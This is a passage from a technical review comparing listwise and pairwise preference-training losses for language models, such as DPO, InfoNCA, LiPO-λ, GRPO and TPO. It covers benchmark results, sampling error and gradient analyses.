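*Soft Preference Optimization* uses a penalty that also applies to responses outside the list. The method samples new responses from the current model and uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the model to the reference. If probability has moved to strange responses outside the data, those responses will start to appear in the samples and raise the penalty. Generating text throughout training takes a lot of compute, so the method refreshes the samples only every several steps.

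In a test with Llama 2 7B, the model trained with this penalty on fresh samples beat the model it started from 60.8% of the time. Replacing the penalty with a likelihood term on preferred responses reduced the win rate to 54.1%. Two penalties computed only on responses in the data gave 59.7% and 59.9%. The comparison used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of nearly two percentage points. The advantage over the likelihood term is probably real, but the advantage over the other two penalties is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

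A KL penalty on fresh samples also does little to protect a particular response. If a correct answer's probability falls from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-30}$, the answer contributes almost nothing to the divergence and will almost certainly never appear in the samples. The penalty limits where the lost probability goes, whereas NCA and the likelihood term act directly on the listed responses.

### Good responses that are not in the list

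None of these remedies can identify a good response that nobody sampled. In the separate-logit model, the probability of every unlisted response changes by the same factor, so a perfect unlisted answer becomes no more likely relative to a nonsensical one. Kaddour acknowledges that the method can only redistribute probability over the candidates it receives, and that it can learn little from a uniformly poor list.

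Training can still affect unlisted responses indirectly, through shared parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, the likelihood of rephrased preferred responses fell more slowly than that of rephrased rejected ones, although the training data contained neither. An unlisted answer that resembles a good listed one can therefore benefit, but similarity in the network doesn't guarantee quality, as the "No" and "Never" example shows.

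If the model solves a problem with probability $a$ on each attempt, a list of $K$ independent samples contains at least one correct response with probability $1-(1-a)^K$. When $a$ is 1%, that probability is about 8% for a list of eight and about 47% for a list of 64. In one of Kaddour's experiments, a random sequence was correct about 0.4% of the time, and around 90% of the initial lists of 32 contained no correct answer.

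Developers can add responses from a stronger model or from people, so that training includes answers that the model being trained would almost never produce. Such lists also contain weaker responses to which this model assigns low probability, and lowering their probability further causes the most squeezing.

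## Offline tests against pairwise training

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses that people or models graded before training began. In published comparisons, models usually improve when developers train on more than two responses per prompt. The listwise cross-entropy loss did clearly worse than pairwise losses in one study but better on some measures in another. Both studies date from 2024 and used models that are small and old by current standards, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but their disagreement still matters when choosing a loss.

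### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses using T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR data set) and to answer users helpfully in dialogue (Anthropic HH). The fine-tuned model generated the lists of eight responses, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. All seven losses used all eight responses, and the pairwise losses used every pair.

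The table shows how often each of two judges preferred the trained model's response to the reference response in the data set. The judges were the reward model that labelled the training lists and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model from Google. The 95% intervals extend about one percentage point either way.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, reward model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
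| Squared error on each label | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy on each label | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Listwise cross-entropy (softmax) | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge loss on all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The softmax loss trails all-pairs DPO by 8 to 18 points, depending on the task and judge. Plackett–Luce, which is also listwise, does no better than all-pairs DPO. LiPO-λ comes first in every column, but it leads DPO by only 1 to 3 points, and the intervals overlap on TL;DR with PaLM 2 as judge.

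In this experiment, the same reward model labelled the training data, selected the best checkpoint of each run and judged the results. It agreed with held-out human choices 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue, so a model could gain some of its win rate by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The softmax loss also scored well behind the pairwise losses when judged by PaLM 2, which was not used for labelling.

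Liu and colleagues then asked people to compare LiPO-λ, all-pairs DPO and Plackett–Luce. On TL;DR, raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett–Luce's 16%, and had no preference in the remaining cases. On HH, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The advantage shrank when the team trained a larger model, an 11-billion-parameter T5, on TL;DR. Raters then chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and DPO 25%. Raters did not judge the softmax loss.

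A smaller test used direct human rankings of three responses to each prompt from the OpenAssistant data set. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference responses, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

### Four graded responses with Mistral 7B

Chen and colleagues tested the listwise cross-entropy loss, which they call InfoNCA, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using UltraFeedback's lists of four rated responses. They compared it with the usual DPO baseline, which uses one pair from each list, and with two versions of DPO that use all four responses.

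The AlpacaEval column shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of a baseline model. The last column shows how often people preferred each model's MT-bench answers to those of the usual DPO model.

| Training | Responses used | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Human preference over DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| DPO, best against one other | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
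| DPO, best against each of the others | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the highest scores from GPT-4, but its advantage over DPO depends on which pairs DPO is trained on. Pairing the best response with each of the other three brings DPO within a point of InfoNCA on AlpacaEval and slightly ahead in human preference, but lowers DPO's score on MT-bench. Training on all six pairs makes little difference on any measure.

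Most of these gaps are also small compared with the likely error. MT-bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so the human percentages have a sampling error of about four points. If the difference between two models' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 2, the average difference has a standard error of 0.22. InfoNCA's lead of 0.29 over the usual DPO model could therefore be partly due to chance.

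Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's advantage over DPO trained on many pairs to InfoNCA's convergence guarantee. The guarantee probably doesn't explain these results, because their default settings prevent the model from reaching the exact solution. The small default α also makes the target almost one-hot, so InfoNCA mostly learned which of the four responses was best.

DPO on the best response against each of the others receives almost the same information as InfoNCA. When all four responses start with equal scores, both losses push the best one up three times as hard as they push each of the others down. They differ only later, when InfoNCA concentrates on whichever losing response has the most list probability. The experiment therefore mainly tests one joint softmax against three separate comparisons and provides little evidence about graded rewards.

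The same study contains a cleaner test of list length. With two responses and such a small α, InfoNCA is almost identical to DPO, so its two-response run can serve as the pairwise baseline.

| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval (%) | NCA, MT-bench | NCA, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.38 | 90.7 | 7.32 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 7.59 | 90.2 | 7.33 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 7.52 | 90.3 |

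The best response was the same in every run, so any gain came from adding worse responses. Longer lists helped on the whole, though not every increase in length did. They also used more compute, since each run made one pass through the prompts and the run with four responses processed twice as many responses as the run with two. A comparison at equal compute would give the pairwise run more prompts or a second pass.

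NCA, the variant that fixes the level of each score, had a much clearer advantage on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two models on pairs of solutions from UltraInteract, a data set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and averaged their results over eight benchmarks. The 7B model scored 24.5 before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Mixtral 8×7B, a larger model, scored 56.3 before, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. On HumanEval, a coding test, the larger model fell from 61.0 to 47.6 after DPO. The 7B model, however, did worse on HumanEval after NCA than after DPO. With pairs, InfoNCA and DPO are the same method, so the drops after DPO suggest that the listwise loss could also lower scores.

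### Why the softmax loss did badly in one study and well in the other

The two studies used the same loss under very different conditions.

| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T5, 770 million parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
| Responses | 8, from the model before this training | 4, from various models |
| Labels | average win probabilities | GPT-4 ratings from 0 to 10 |
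| Target for a clear best response | at most 0.23 | almost 1 |
| Score scale β | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Main DPO baseline | all pairs | one pair |
| Judges | reward model, PaLM 2 | GPT-4, people |

Dense labels alone can't explain why the loss worked on UltraFeedback but not on Liu and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues blame dense labels because their lists contained many plausible responses, unlike, for example, the recommendation lists of Chen, Tan and colleagues. But UltraFeedback's lists also contain several. In examples that Chen and colleagues print, the rejected responses have ratings between 6 and 7.5.

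The conversion from labels to targets kept the T5 targets flat, which is another possible explanation. This is an inference from the formulas, and Liu and colleagues do not propose it.

The gradients show how a flat target could hurt. Suppose the order of the eight responses is certain and all scores start equal. The softmax loss and all-pairs DPO then push the responses in exactly the same proportions, but DPO's coefficients are 32 times as large. This probably mattered little at first, because Liu and colleagues used Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales gradients. The important difference is that the softmax loss stops separating the scores once the best is log 15, or 2.7, above the worst, while all-pairs DPO never stops separating them. If the reward model is less certain, the softmax loss stops at a smaller gap, but DPO is unaffected as long as the order stays the same.

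The other losses in the experiment broadly fit this pattern. With the same labels, squared error stops at a gap of 0.9 between the best and worst scores, and sigmoid cross-entropy at 5.4. The hinge loss continues until neighbouring responses are at least 1 apart, which requires a gap of 7. Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ have no stopping point. The three losses with the smallest final gaps have the three lowest win rates in every column. Sigmoid cross-entropy is a partial exception because it does worse than softmax despite allowing a larger gap, possibly because it also fixes the absolute level of each score.

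If this explanation is right, the softmax-trained model may have lost because it stayed closer to its starting point. A win rate measured by the reward model tends to favour a policy that moves further towards high rewards, at least until the policy starts exploiting errors. Comparing the losses at equal KL divergence from the reference model would show whether the softmax loss improves the model less for the same movement or just moves it less. Chen and colleagues report similar divergences for their DPO and InfoNCA models, 0.53 and 0.47, so divergence is unlikely to explain the difference between those two.

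An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the eight responses and the reward model of Liu and colleagues but replacing their targets with a softmax at a small α. If the sharper targets closed the gap with DPO, the conversion would be the cause. If the gap remained, the density of good responses would be the better explanation.

The closest published test is by Chen and colleagues, who varied α. At their largest value, 3.33, ratings of 8, 7, 6 and 4 give targets of 0.39, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12, so the best response's target is about 1.5 times an equal share, compared with at most 1.9 times in the T5 experiment. MT-bench scores depended less on α than on β, which suggests that a flat target doesn't ruin training by itself. But β also affects how soon the gradient fades. At β = 0.01, those flat targets still require a gap of 120 between the log-likelihood ratios of the best and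 worst responses, so training could continue for a long time before that happens. The T5 targets, at β = 0.05, require a gap of at most 54.

The results across the seven losses favour the flat-target explanation, and the variation of α weakens it a little. Neither study settles the question.

### Longer lists and better pairs

The evidence for training on more than two responses is stronger than the evidence for any particular listwise loss. Liu and colleagues found that most losses, including DPO on all pairs, gave better results on TL;DR when lists grew beyond two responses. Only LiPO-λ improved reliably as the lists became even longer.

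In 2024, Zhao and colleagues built lists of eight responses, combining some from UltraFeedback with others written by a Llama 3 model, and graded them with the reward model ArmoRM. They trained Mistral 7B with several losses and measured how often judges preferred each trained model to the starting model. The last column averages the three measures shown and a fourth, the win rate according to ArmoRM.

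| Loss | Separate preference model | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 71.9 | 74.8 | 52.2 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 84.4 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 85.3 | 82.8 | 61.6 | 78.3 |
| Plackett–Luce | 83.8 | 83.5 | 66.6 | 79.4 |
| LiPO-λ | 85.1 | 86.1 | 69.1 | 80.7 |
| Smoothed NDCG | 85.0 | 87.5 | 67.8 | 80.9 |

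Using the whole list instead of one pair raises the average by 11 to 13 points. The five methods that use the whole list are within three points of one another. Their order is uncertain because LiPO-λ's lead over smoothed NDCG on MT-bench amounts to one question out of 80. The main comparison leaves out the listwise cross-entropy loss, so it can't help resolve the earlier conflict.

The gain is large partly because the baseline is poor. The single pair always contains the best and the worst response, and a model may learn little from two responses it can already tell apart easily. The gain was smaller with Qwen2 0.5B, a much smaller model. Training on the single pair averaged 57.1 on the same four measures, all-pairs DPO 58.7 and smoothed NDCG 60.2.

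Comparing the best response with all the others worked about as well as training on every pair. Zhao and colleagues conclude that variety among rejected responses matters more than variety among preferred ones. This agrees with the human preferences in the Mistral experiment by Chen and colleagues, where pairing the best response with all three others helped but adding the remaining pairs did not.

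A model that ranks a list more accurately may also not write better responses. Zhou and colleagues motivate their ranking loss by noting that trained models put responses in the preferred order less than 60% of the time on standard data sets. In the published version of their work, Zhao and colleagues report that losses based on NDCG improve this accuracy more than Bradley–Terry losses do. But they also found that a closer approximation to NDCG tended to make the trained model worse. They suggest that forcing an exact order on several good responses can lower the likelihood of some of them.

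LIRE's main results, by contrast, come from training on pairs, so they provide little evidence about the effect of list length. On HH dialogue with Alpaca 7B, Zhu and colleagues report average win rates of 76.5% for LIRE and 72.8% for DPO, measured with two reward models. People preferred LIRE's responses to DPO's 52% of the time. Extending the lists to four and six responses raised the win rate measured by the reward model that graded the training data, but with diminishing returns. Zhu and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to sampling the extra responses from one model of average quality.

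### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, first posted in 2025, reports the most direct recent test of the listwise cross-entropy loss. UltraFeedback rates qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and the paper's method, λ-DPO, computes a target distribution for each quality and averages these distributions with weights λ. λ-DPO is unrelated to LiPO-λ. The baselines are DPO and SimPO, a pairwise method that needs no reference model. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

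| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2 | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 |

Most of the gain seems to come from listwise training rather than from mixing the ratings. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on one quality at a time, it averaged between 45.5 and 45.8, which keeps about three quarters of the improvement over DPO.

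The improvement was uneven, however. About three quarters of the single-quality gain came from one benchmark, ARC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about one point lower than with DPO. The largest gain for Llama 3 8B was 12.8 points on WSC273, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles. The other three models gained 3.3 to 3.7 points on WSC273, or nine to ten puzzles each.

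It is also unclear how much DPO and SimPO changed these models, because the results table has no scores for the untrained models. With Llama 3.2 1B, the two methods have identical scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which could mean that both left the model close to where it started. If so, part of λ-DPO's advantage may come from larger effective steps. The comparison also has no all-pairs DPO baseline, and multiple-choice accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a model follows preferences.

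Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, change the form of the feedback by training on choices from several responses and on rankings of the top few. They use two choice models. The first is the multinomial logit, which for a single choice gives the cross-entropy loss with a one-hot target. The second is a version of the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the more they differ from a central ranking. They report better alignment than with pairwise training, provided the choice model suits the data.

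*Beyond Pairs* (2026) objects that listwise methods assume a strict order from best to worst. It replaces the ranked list with a graph of preferences and reports better results than pairwise DPO and listwise baselines on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (APPS). The objection applies to Plackett–Luce but applies less to the listwise cross-entropy loss, which gives tied responses equal targets.

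### Use outside language-model experiments

Wang and colleagues report that Diffusion LAIR outperformed other preference-training methods in tests of image generation and editing on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

Developers can also use one of these losses, NCA, without implementing it themselves. Chen and colleagues thank a GitHub user in their acknowledgements for adding it to TRL, an open-source library for training language models on preferences and rewards. Its inclusion in TRL isn't evidence that a company used it to train a released model.

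## Training on fresh groups of responses

Online training replaces the fixed data set with responses that the model writes as it learns. Kaddour and Qu and colleagues both apply the listwise cross-entropy loss in this way, mostly to tasks with an automatic checker. One round of training has five steps:

1. Copy the current model and keep the copy fixed as the sampling policy.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each.
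3. Grade every response.
4. Compute the target probabilities for each list and freeze them.
5. Take one or more gradient steps on the loss, recomputing the list probabilities before each one.

The next round starts with the updated model and new responses. In their mathematics runs, Qu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 256 prompts, took one gradient step on each half of the batch, and discarded the responses. Kaddour usually trained on each list four times.

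The main rival is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the developers of DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024. It follows the same loop but replaces the cross-entropy loss with a policy gradient, which raises or lowers each response's log-likelihood in proportion to its advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the average reward of the list instead, so that

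$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the list and $g$ is the direction in which the parameters move. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. When developers take several steps on the same responses, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one. Clipping removes the push on a token once this ratio has moved too far, typically above 1.2 for a good response or below 0.8 for a bad one.

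### A policy-gradient step as a reverse-KL step

Qu and colleagues prove that the first GRPO step in each round is also a step on the reverse KL divergence from the list probabilities to a softmax of the advantages. With β = 1, the reverse KL's gradient coefficient is $p_i(d_i-\bar d)$, where $d_i=s_i-A_i$ and $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$ under the list probabilities. Before the first step, the model is still identical to the sampling policy. If the scores are log ratios to that policy, they are all zero, which makes every $p_i$ equal to $1/K$ and every $d_i$ equal to $-A_i$. The advantages average to zero, so $\bar d=0$ and

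$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial\ell_i}=-\frac{A_i}{K}.$$

Gradient descent reverses the sign, which gives exactly the policy gradient above.

The two methods differ after this step. Let $\rho_i$ be the response's current likelihood divided by its likelihood under the sampling policy. The unclipped policy gradient pushes each response by $\rho_iA_i/K$, whereas the reverse KL pushes it by $p_i(\bar d-d_i)$. The difference grows in proportion to $\max_i|\rho_i-1|$. Unlike the policy gradient, the reverse-KL step includes a correction that keeps the pushes summing to zero and a term that pulls the scores back together as they spread.

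For example, if a group has one correct and one wrong response, with advantages of 1 and −1, the implied target probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The list probabilities match this target when the scores reach 1 and −1, and the reverse KL then has no gradient. At those scores, the policy gradient still pushes the correct response up by 1.36 and the wrong one down by 0.18. GRPO's clipping would have stopped both pushes earlier, but at limits that don't depend on the rewards.

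In a Countdown run with one gradient step per round, the reverse KL and GRPO had nearly identical training curves, consistent with the proof. The forward KL, which is the cross-entropy version, learned faster early on.

### The targets behind existing methods

Subtracting the mean reward does not change the output of a softmax, so only the number that divides the rewards affects the implied target. Qu and colleagues use this fact to classify the existing methods.

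| Method | Advantage | Implied target |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DAPO, CISPO, GSPO | (r − mean) / standard deviation | softmax(r / standard deviation) |
| Dr. GRPO | r − mean | softmax(r) |
| RLOO | r − mean of the other responses | softmax(r × K/(K − 1)) |
| MaxRL | (r − mean) / mean | softmax(r / mean) |

Methods in the same row can still behave differently, because they can differ in more than the target. DAPO, for example, also changes the clipping limits and filters out lists whose rewards are all equal.

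Even with the same target, cross-entropy and a policy gradient weight prompts differently. When rewards are pass-or-fail, the first step of either method pushes all correct responses in a list up equally and all wrong ones down equally, and the pushes sum to zero. The two first steps therefore have the same direction within a list and differ only in size. The table gives the total upward push on the correct responses at that step, in lists of eight.

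| Correct responses | GRPO | Cross-entropy, GRPO's target | Dr. GRPO | Cross-entropy, Dr. GRPO's target | MaxRL | Cross-entropy, MaxRL's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

GRPO's gradient is equally large for a prompt with one success and a prompt with seven. With the same target, the cross-entropy gradient is about five times as large for the prompt with one success as for the prompt with seven. Switching between the two losses therefore changes how much the model learns from hard and easy prompts, even when an experiment matches their targets.

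*SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) isolates something close to this effect. It keeps GRPO's clipped objective but sets the advantages to $A_i=Kq_i-1$, where $q$ is a softmax of $r/\alpha$. Dividing by $K$ gives $q_i-1/K$, which is the first cross-entropy step with log-ratio scores. The advantages then stay fixed for the rest of the round, so the method keeps the cross-entropy loss's initial step without its later corrections.

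For pass-or-fail rewards, they work out how strongly the expected update raises the model's success rate $a$ on a prompt. In long lists, the weight is

$$\omega(a)=\frac{e^{1/\alpha}-1}{1-a+a\,e^{1/\alpha}},$$

compared with $1/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ for GRPO. At α = 0.1, prompts that the model solves 1%, 50% and 99% of the time have weights of about 100, 2 and 1. GRPO's weights are 10, 2 and 10.

A large weight on easy prompts does not necessarily waste much training, because a success rate near 100% may barely change with the parameters. Hernandez and colleagues therefore measured how much of the gradient came from prompts that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share was 36.4% for GRPO and 10.0% for SoftmaxGRPO. On Countdown the difference was smaller, with 9.6% for GRPO and 5.1% for SoftmaxGRPO.

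SoftmaxGRPO was modestly more accurate than GRPO when the checker was exact. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 75.8% with SoftmaxGRPO and 73.5% with GRPO on GSM8K, 58.1% and 57.7% on Countdown, and 51.8% and 50.9% on DeepMath. The gains were larger, from 1.2 to 7.0 points, when the reward only measured how similar the answer was to a reference.

The temperature α also affected GSM8K accuracy. With lists of eight, accuracy was 75% or higher for α between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell to 61.1% at α = 1, possibly because the advantages shrink as α grows while the KL penalty towards the reference model keeps its strength. Qu and colleagues trained without that penalty, and their runs at α = 1 didn't collapse.

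### Sparse rewards in small models

Kaddour tested sparse rewards on a two-layer transformer. The model had to reverse a binary string, and it got a reward only if the whole output was correct. A random guess at a string of length 10 is correct once in 1,024 attempts, so at the start of training a batch of 100 prompts with eight responses each contains less than one success on average.

The table shows the share of strings with any mistake at the end of training. TPO is Kaddour's method, Target Policy Optimization. All methods used the same number of prompts, so PPO, which samples one response per prompt, used an eighth as many responses as the others.

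| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| PPO | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | over 95% |

Kaddour added a KL penalty towards the sampling policy to strengthen the GRPO baseline. GRPO also solved the task when it instead received a reward for each correct token. With a vocabulary of 16 tokens, GRPO reached 1% error in 148 steps and TPO reached it in 102.

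A second set of runs equalised the number of responses instead of the number of prompts. At length 10, TPO's error was then 19.0% and GRPO's was 48.7%. Kaddour describes this change as affecting only the methods that sample one response per prompt, so TPO apparently ran with the same settings both times. Its error in the first set was 7.4%, which suggests that results vary a lot between sets of runs. TPO's lead over GRPO is far larger than that variation, but its exact size is uncertain.

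Longer lists helped TPO steadily. With strings of length 8, Kaddour averaged 30 runs for each list length:

| Responses per list | TPO error | GRPO error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 5.2% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 32 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| 64 | 0.36% | 5.6% |

These gains may come partly from standardising, which produces sharper targets for longer lists, and they are subject to the same variation between runs. In other tests with lists of 32, GRPO finished at 6.3% and 12.7%, and TPO at 0.05%.

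TPO was much less sensitive than GRPO to the number of passes over each batch. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes, TPO's final error stayed below 2.3%, while GRPO's was 4.3%, 37.6%, 6.3%, 3.3% and 1.1% respectively. GRPO can therefore do well on this task, but only with the right number of passes. Extra passes mainly made TPO learn faster. After 400 rounds, its error was 0.2% with four passes and 1.1% with one.

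Kaddour attributes TPO's stability partly to its gradient vanishing when the list probabilities reach the target. In the experiment with strings of length 8 and lists of 32, TPO's gradient norm rose while the model was learning, then fell close to zero by about round 300. GRPO's gradient stayed large even after its error levelled off at 12.7%.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate this property. Every round has a new target, which differs from the model's list probabilities whenever the rewards in the list differ. The gradient can therefore fade across rounds only if lists with mixed rewards become rare or the failures in them already have almost no list probability. TPO had nearly solved the task, so most of its lists contained only successes. Apart from the KL penalty, GRPO's gradient would also vanish on those lists.

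TPO also gives more weight than GRPO to most hard prompts. Kaddour analyses a choice between ten actions, one of them correct, in which every action is graded and the scores are log-probabilities. If the model chooses correctly 10% of the time, the prompt's weight is 0.73 under TPO and 0.33 under GRPO, on a scale where supervised training on the correct answer has a weight of 1. Below a success rate of about 0.15%, however, the formulas give the prompt more weight under GRPO, because TPO's target multiplies the correct action's odds by a fixed factor of 28, which adds little to a tiny probability.

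The old model's probabilities are an essential part of the target. When Kaddour left them out, the error at length 10 rose from 7.4% to over 99%. Tied lists are a likely explanation. With the old probabilities in the target, a list of eight failures has no effect on the first step. Without them, the list's target is uniform, and because TPO's scores are plain log-likelihoods, training makes the eight failures equally likely. About 99% of the lists at length 10 initially contain only failures, so these updates could easily outweigh those from the rare successes. Methods whose scores are log ratios to the sampling policy don't have this problem, because a uniform target matches the model at the start of the round.

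Replacing the target with a plain policy gradient that used the same responses and standardised rewards also left the error above 99%.

### Language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

Kaddour also compared TPO with GRPO on two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 16 responses per prompt. On GSM8K, TPO brought Qwen3-1.7B to 50% accuracy about ten steps before GRPO did, but both methods finished at roughly 85% to 87%.

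The gap was much wider on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. TPO reached a score of about 0.96 with both models. GRPO reached about 0.81 with the DeepSeek model and stayed near zero for 300 steps with Qwen. These are average scores on the training prompts, not on held-out problems. Results on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle, followed a similar pattern.

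GRPO's failure with Qwen may be partly due to the settings used. Kaddour mentions a KL penalty only for the GSM8K runs, although removing it had severely impaired GRPO in the small-transformer experiments. The learning rate was also ten times what Qu and colleagues used for models of similar size. Tuning these settings separately for each method would make the comparison fairer.

Qu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Countdown, mathematics, programming and geometry problems with diagrams. They compared GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL each with a forward-KL and a reverse-KL version that used the same temperature. They did this for five combinations of task and model, giving 15 comparisons for forward KL and 15 for reverse KL. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

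During training, the forward KL beat the matching policy gradient in 13 of 15 settings on Pass@1 and in all 15 on Pass@k. The reverse KL did so in 13 settings on Pass@1 and 11 on Pass@k. The forward KL beat the reverse KL on Pass@k in 13 settings, which fits its tendency to keep some probability on every good response.

The next table shows the final results on mathematics benchmarks, with Pass@1 followed by Pass@k in each cell. Before training, the smaller model scored 22.0 and 40.2, and the larger one 33.3 and 50.0.

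| Model | Matched method | Policy gradient | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 32.5, 42.1 | 35.3, 46.1 | 35.0, 42.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dr. GRPO | 32.2, 42.2 | 33.4, 42.5 | 32.9, 43.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MaxRL | 32.4, 42.8 | 35.0, 45.6 | 33.6, 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 47.6, 54.5 | 50.3, 58.3 | 48.7, 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. GRPO | 49.1, 60.4 | 49.5, 59.4 | 47.7, 56.9 |
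| Qwen3-8B | MaxRL | 48.6, 58.2 | 50.5, 63.1 | 50.6, 60.3 |

The forward KL has a higher Pass@1 than Dr. GRPO in all six rows, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and a higher Pass@k in five. In the sixth, with the 8B model, Dr. GRPO's Pass@k is one point higher.

The Pass@k figures are averages over only four benchmarks, three of which are small competition sets. The forward KL's 3.8-point lead over GRPO with the 8B model comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has 40 problems. GRPO scored slightly higher on the two AIME sets.

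The reverse KL's gains are harder to explain. With only two small steps per round, the likelihood ratios should stay close to 1, so in theory its updates should be nearly the same as the policy gradient's. Yet the reverse KL scored 2.5 points higher than GRPO on Pass@1 with the 1.7B model. Chance or the slight difference in how the two methods clip might explain some of this gap. Qu and colleagues don't report how many runs they made in each setting.

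A larger test used Qwen3-14B and about 53,000 problems. The forward KL took 70 steps to match GRPO's best result from 200 steps, and then surpassed it. The reverse KL matched GRPO on Pass@1 and kept a higher Pass@k. On Countdown, the listwise versions also outperformed the policy gradient with models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

In tests on Countdown with 2 to 32 responses per prompt, the advantage over GRPO was largest for short lists. Kaddour's results show a similar tendency. The gap was 10 to 15 points for lists of four and eight and under 2 points for lists of 32, but it widened again at 64.

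### Why the comparison within the list matters

When Qu and colleagues replaced the listwise loss with reward-weighted fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B was far less accurate than with either GRPO or the listwise versions.

The target can't be responsible, since it was the same, and the average direction of the first step is also the same if the log-likelihoods are sums over tokens. At the start of a round, the listwise gradient is

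$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Reward-weighted fine-tuning has only the first sum. For responses sampled from the current model, the second sum is zero on average, because raising some responses' probabilities must lower others'. In any one batch, however, the second sum cancels much of the noise in the first, so updates are noisier without it. Qu and colleagues also attribute the method's failure to noise. But they average log-likelihoods over tokens, so the second sum need not be zero on average, and omitting it may also have caused a systematic drift.

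Their result doesn't rule out weighted likelihood in other settings. Shu and colleagues fit a similar target with weighted fine-tuning on responses from the reference model. A fixed set of responses can also be large enough to average out the noise. *Follow the Winners* (2026) trains the model by cross-entropy towards the winners of sampled groups. Its framework includes RAFT, an earlier method that keeps only the best response in each group.

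### Lists with equal rewards

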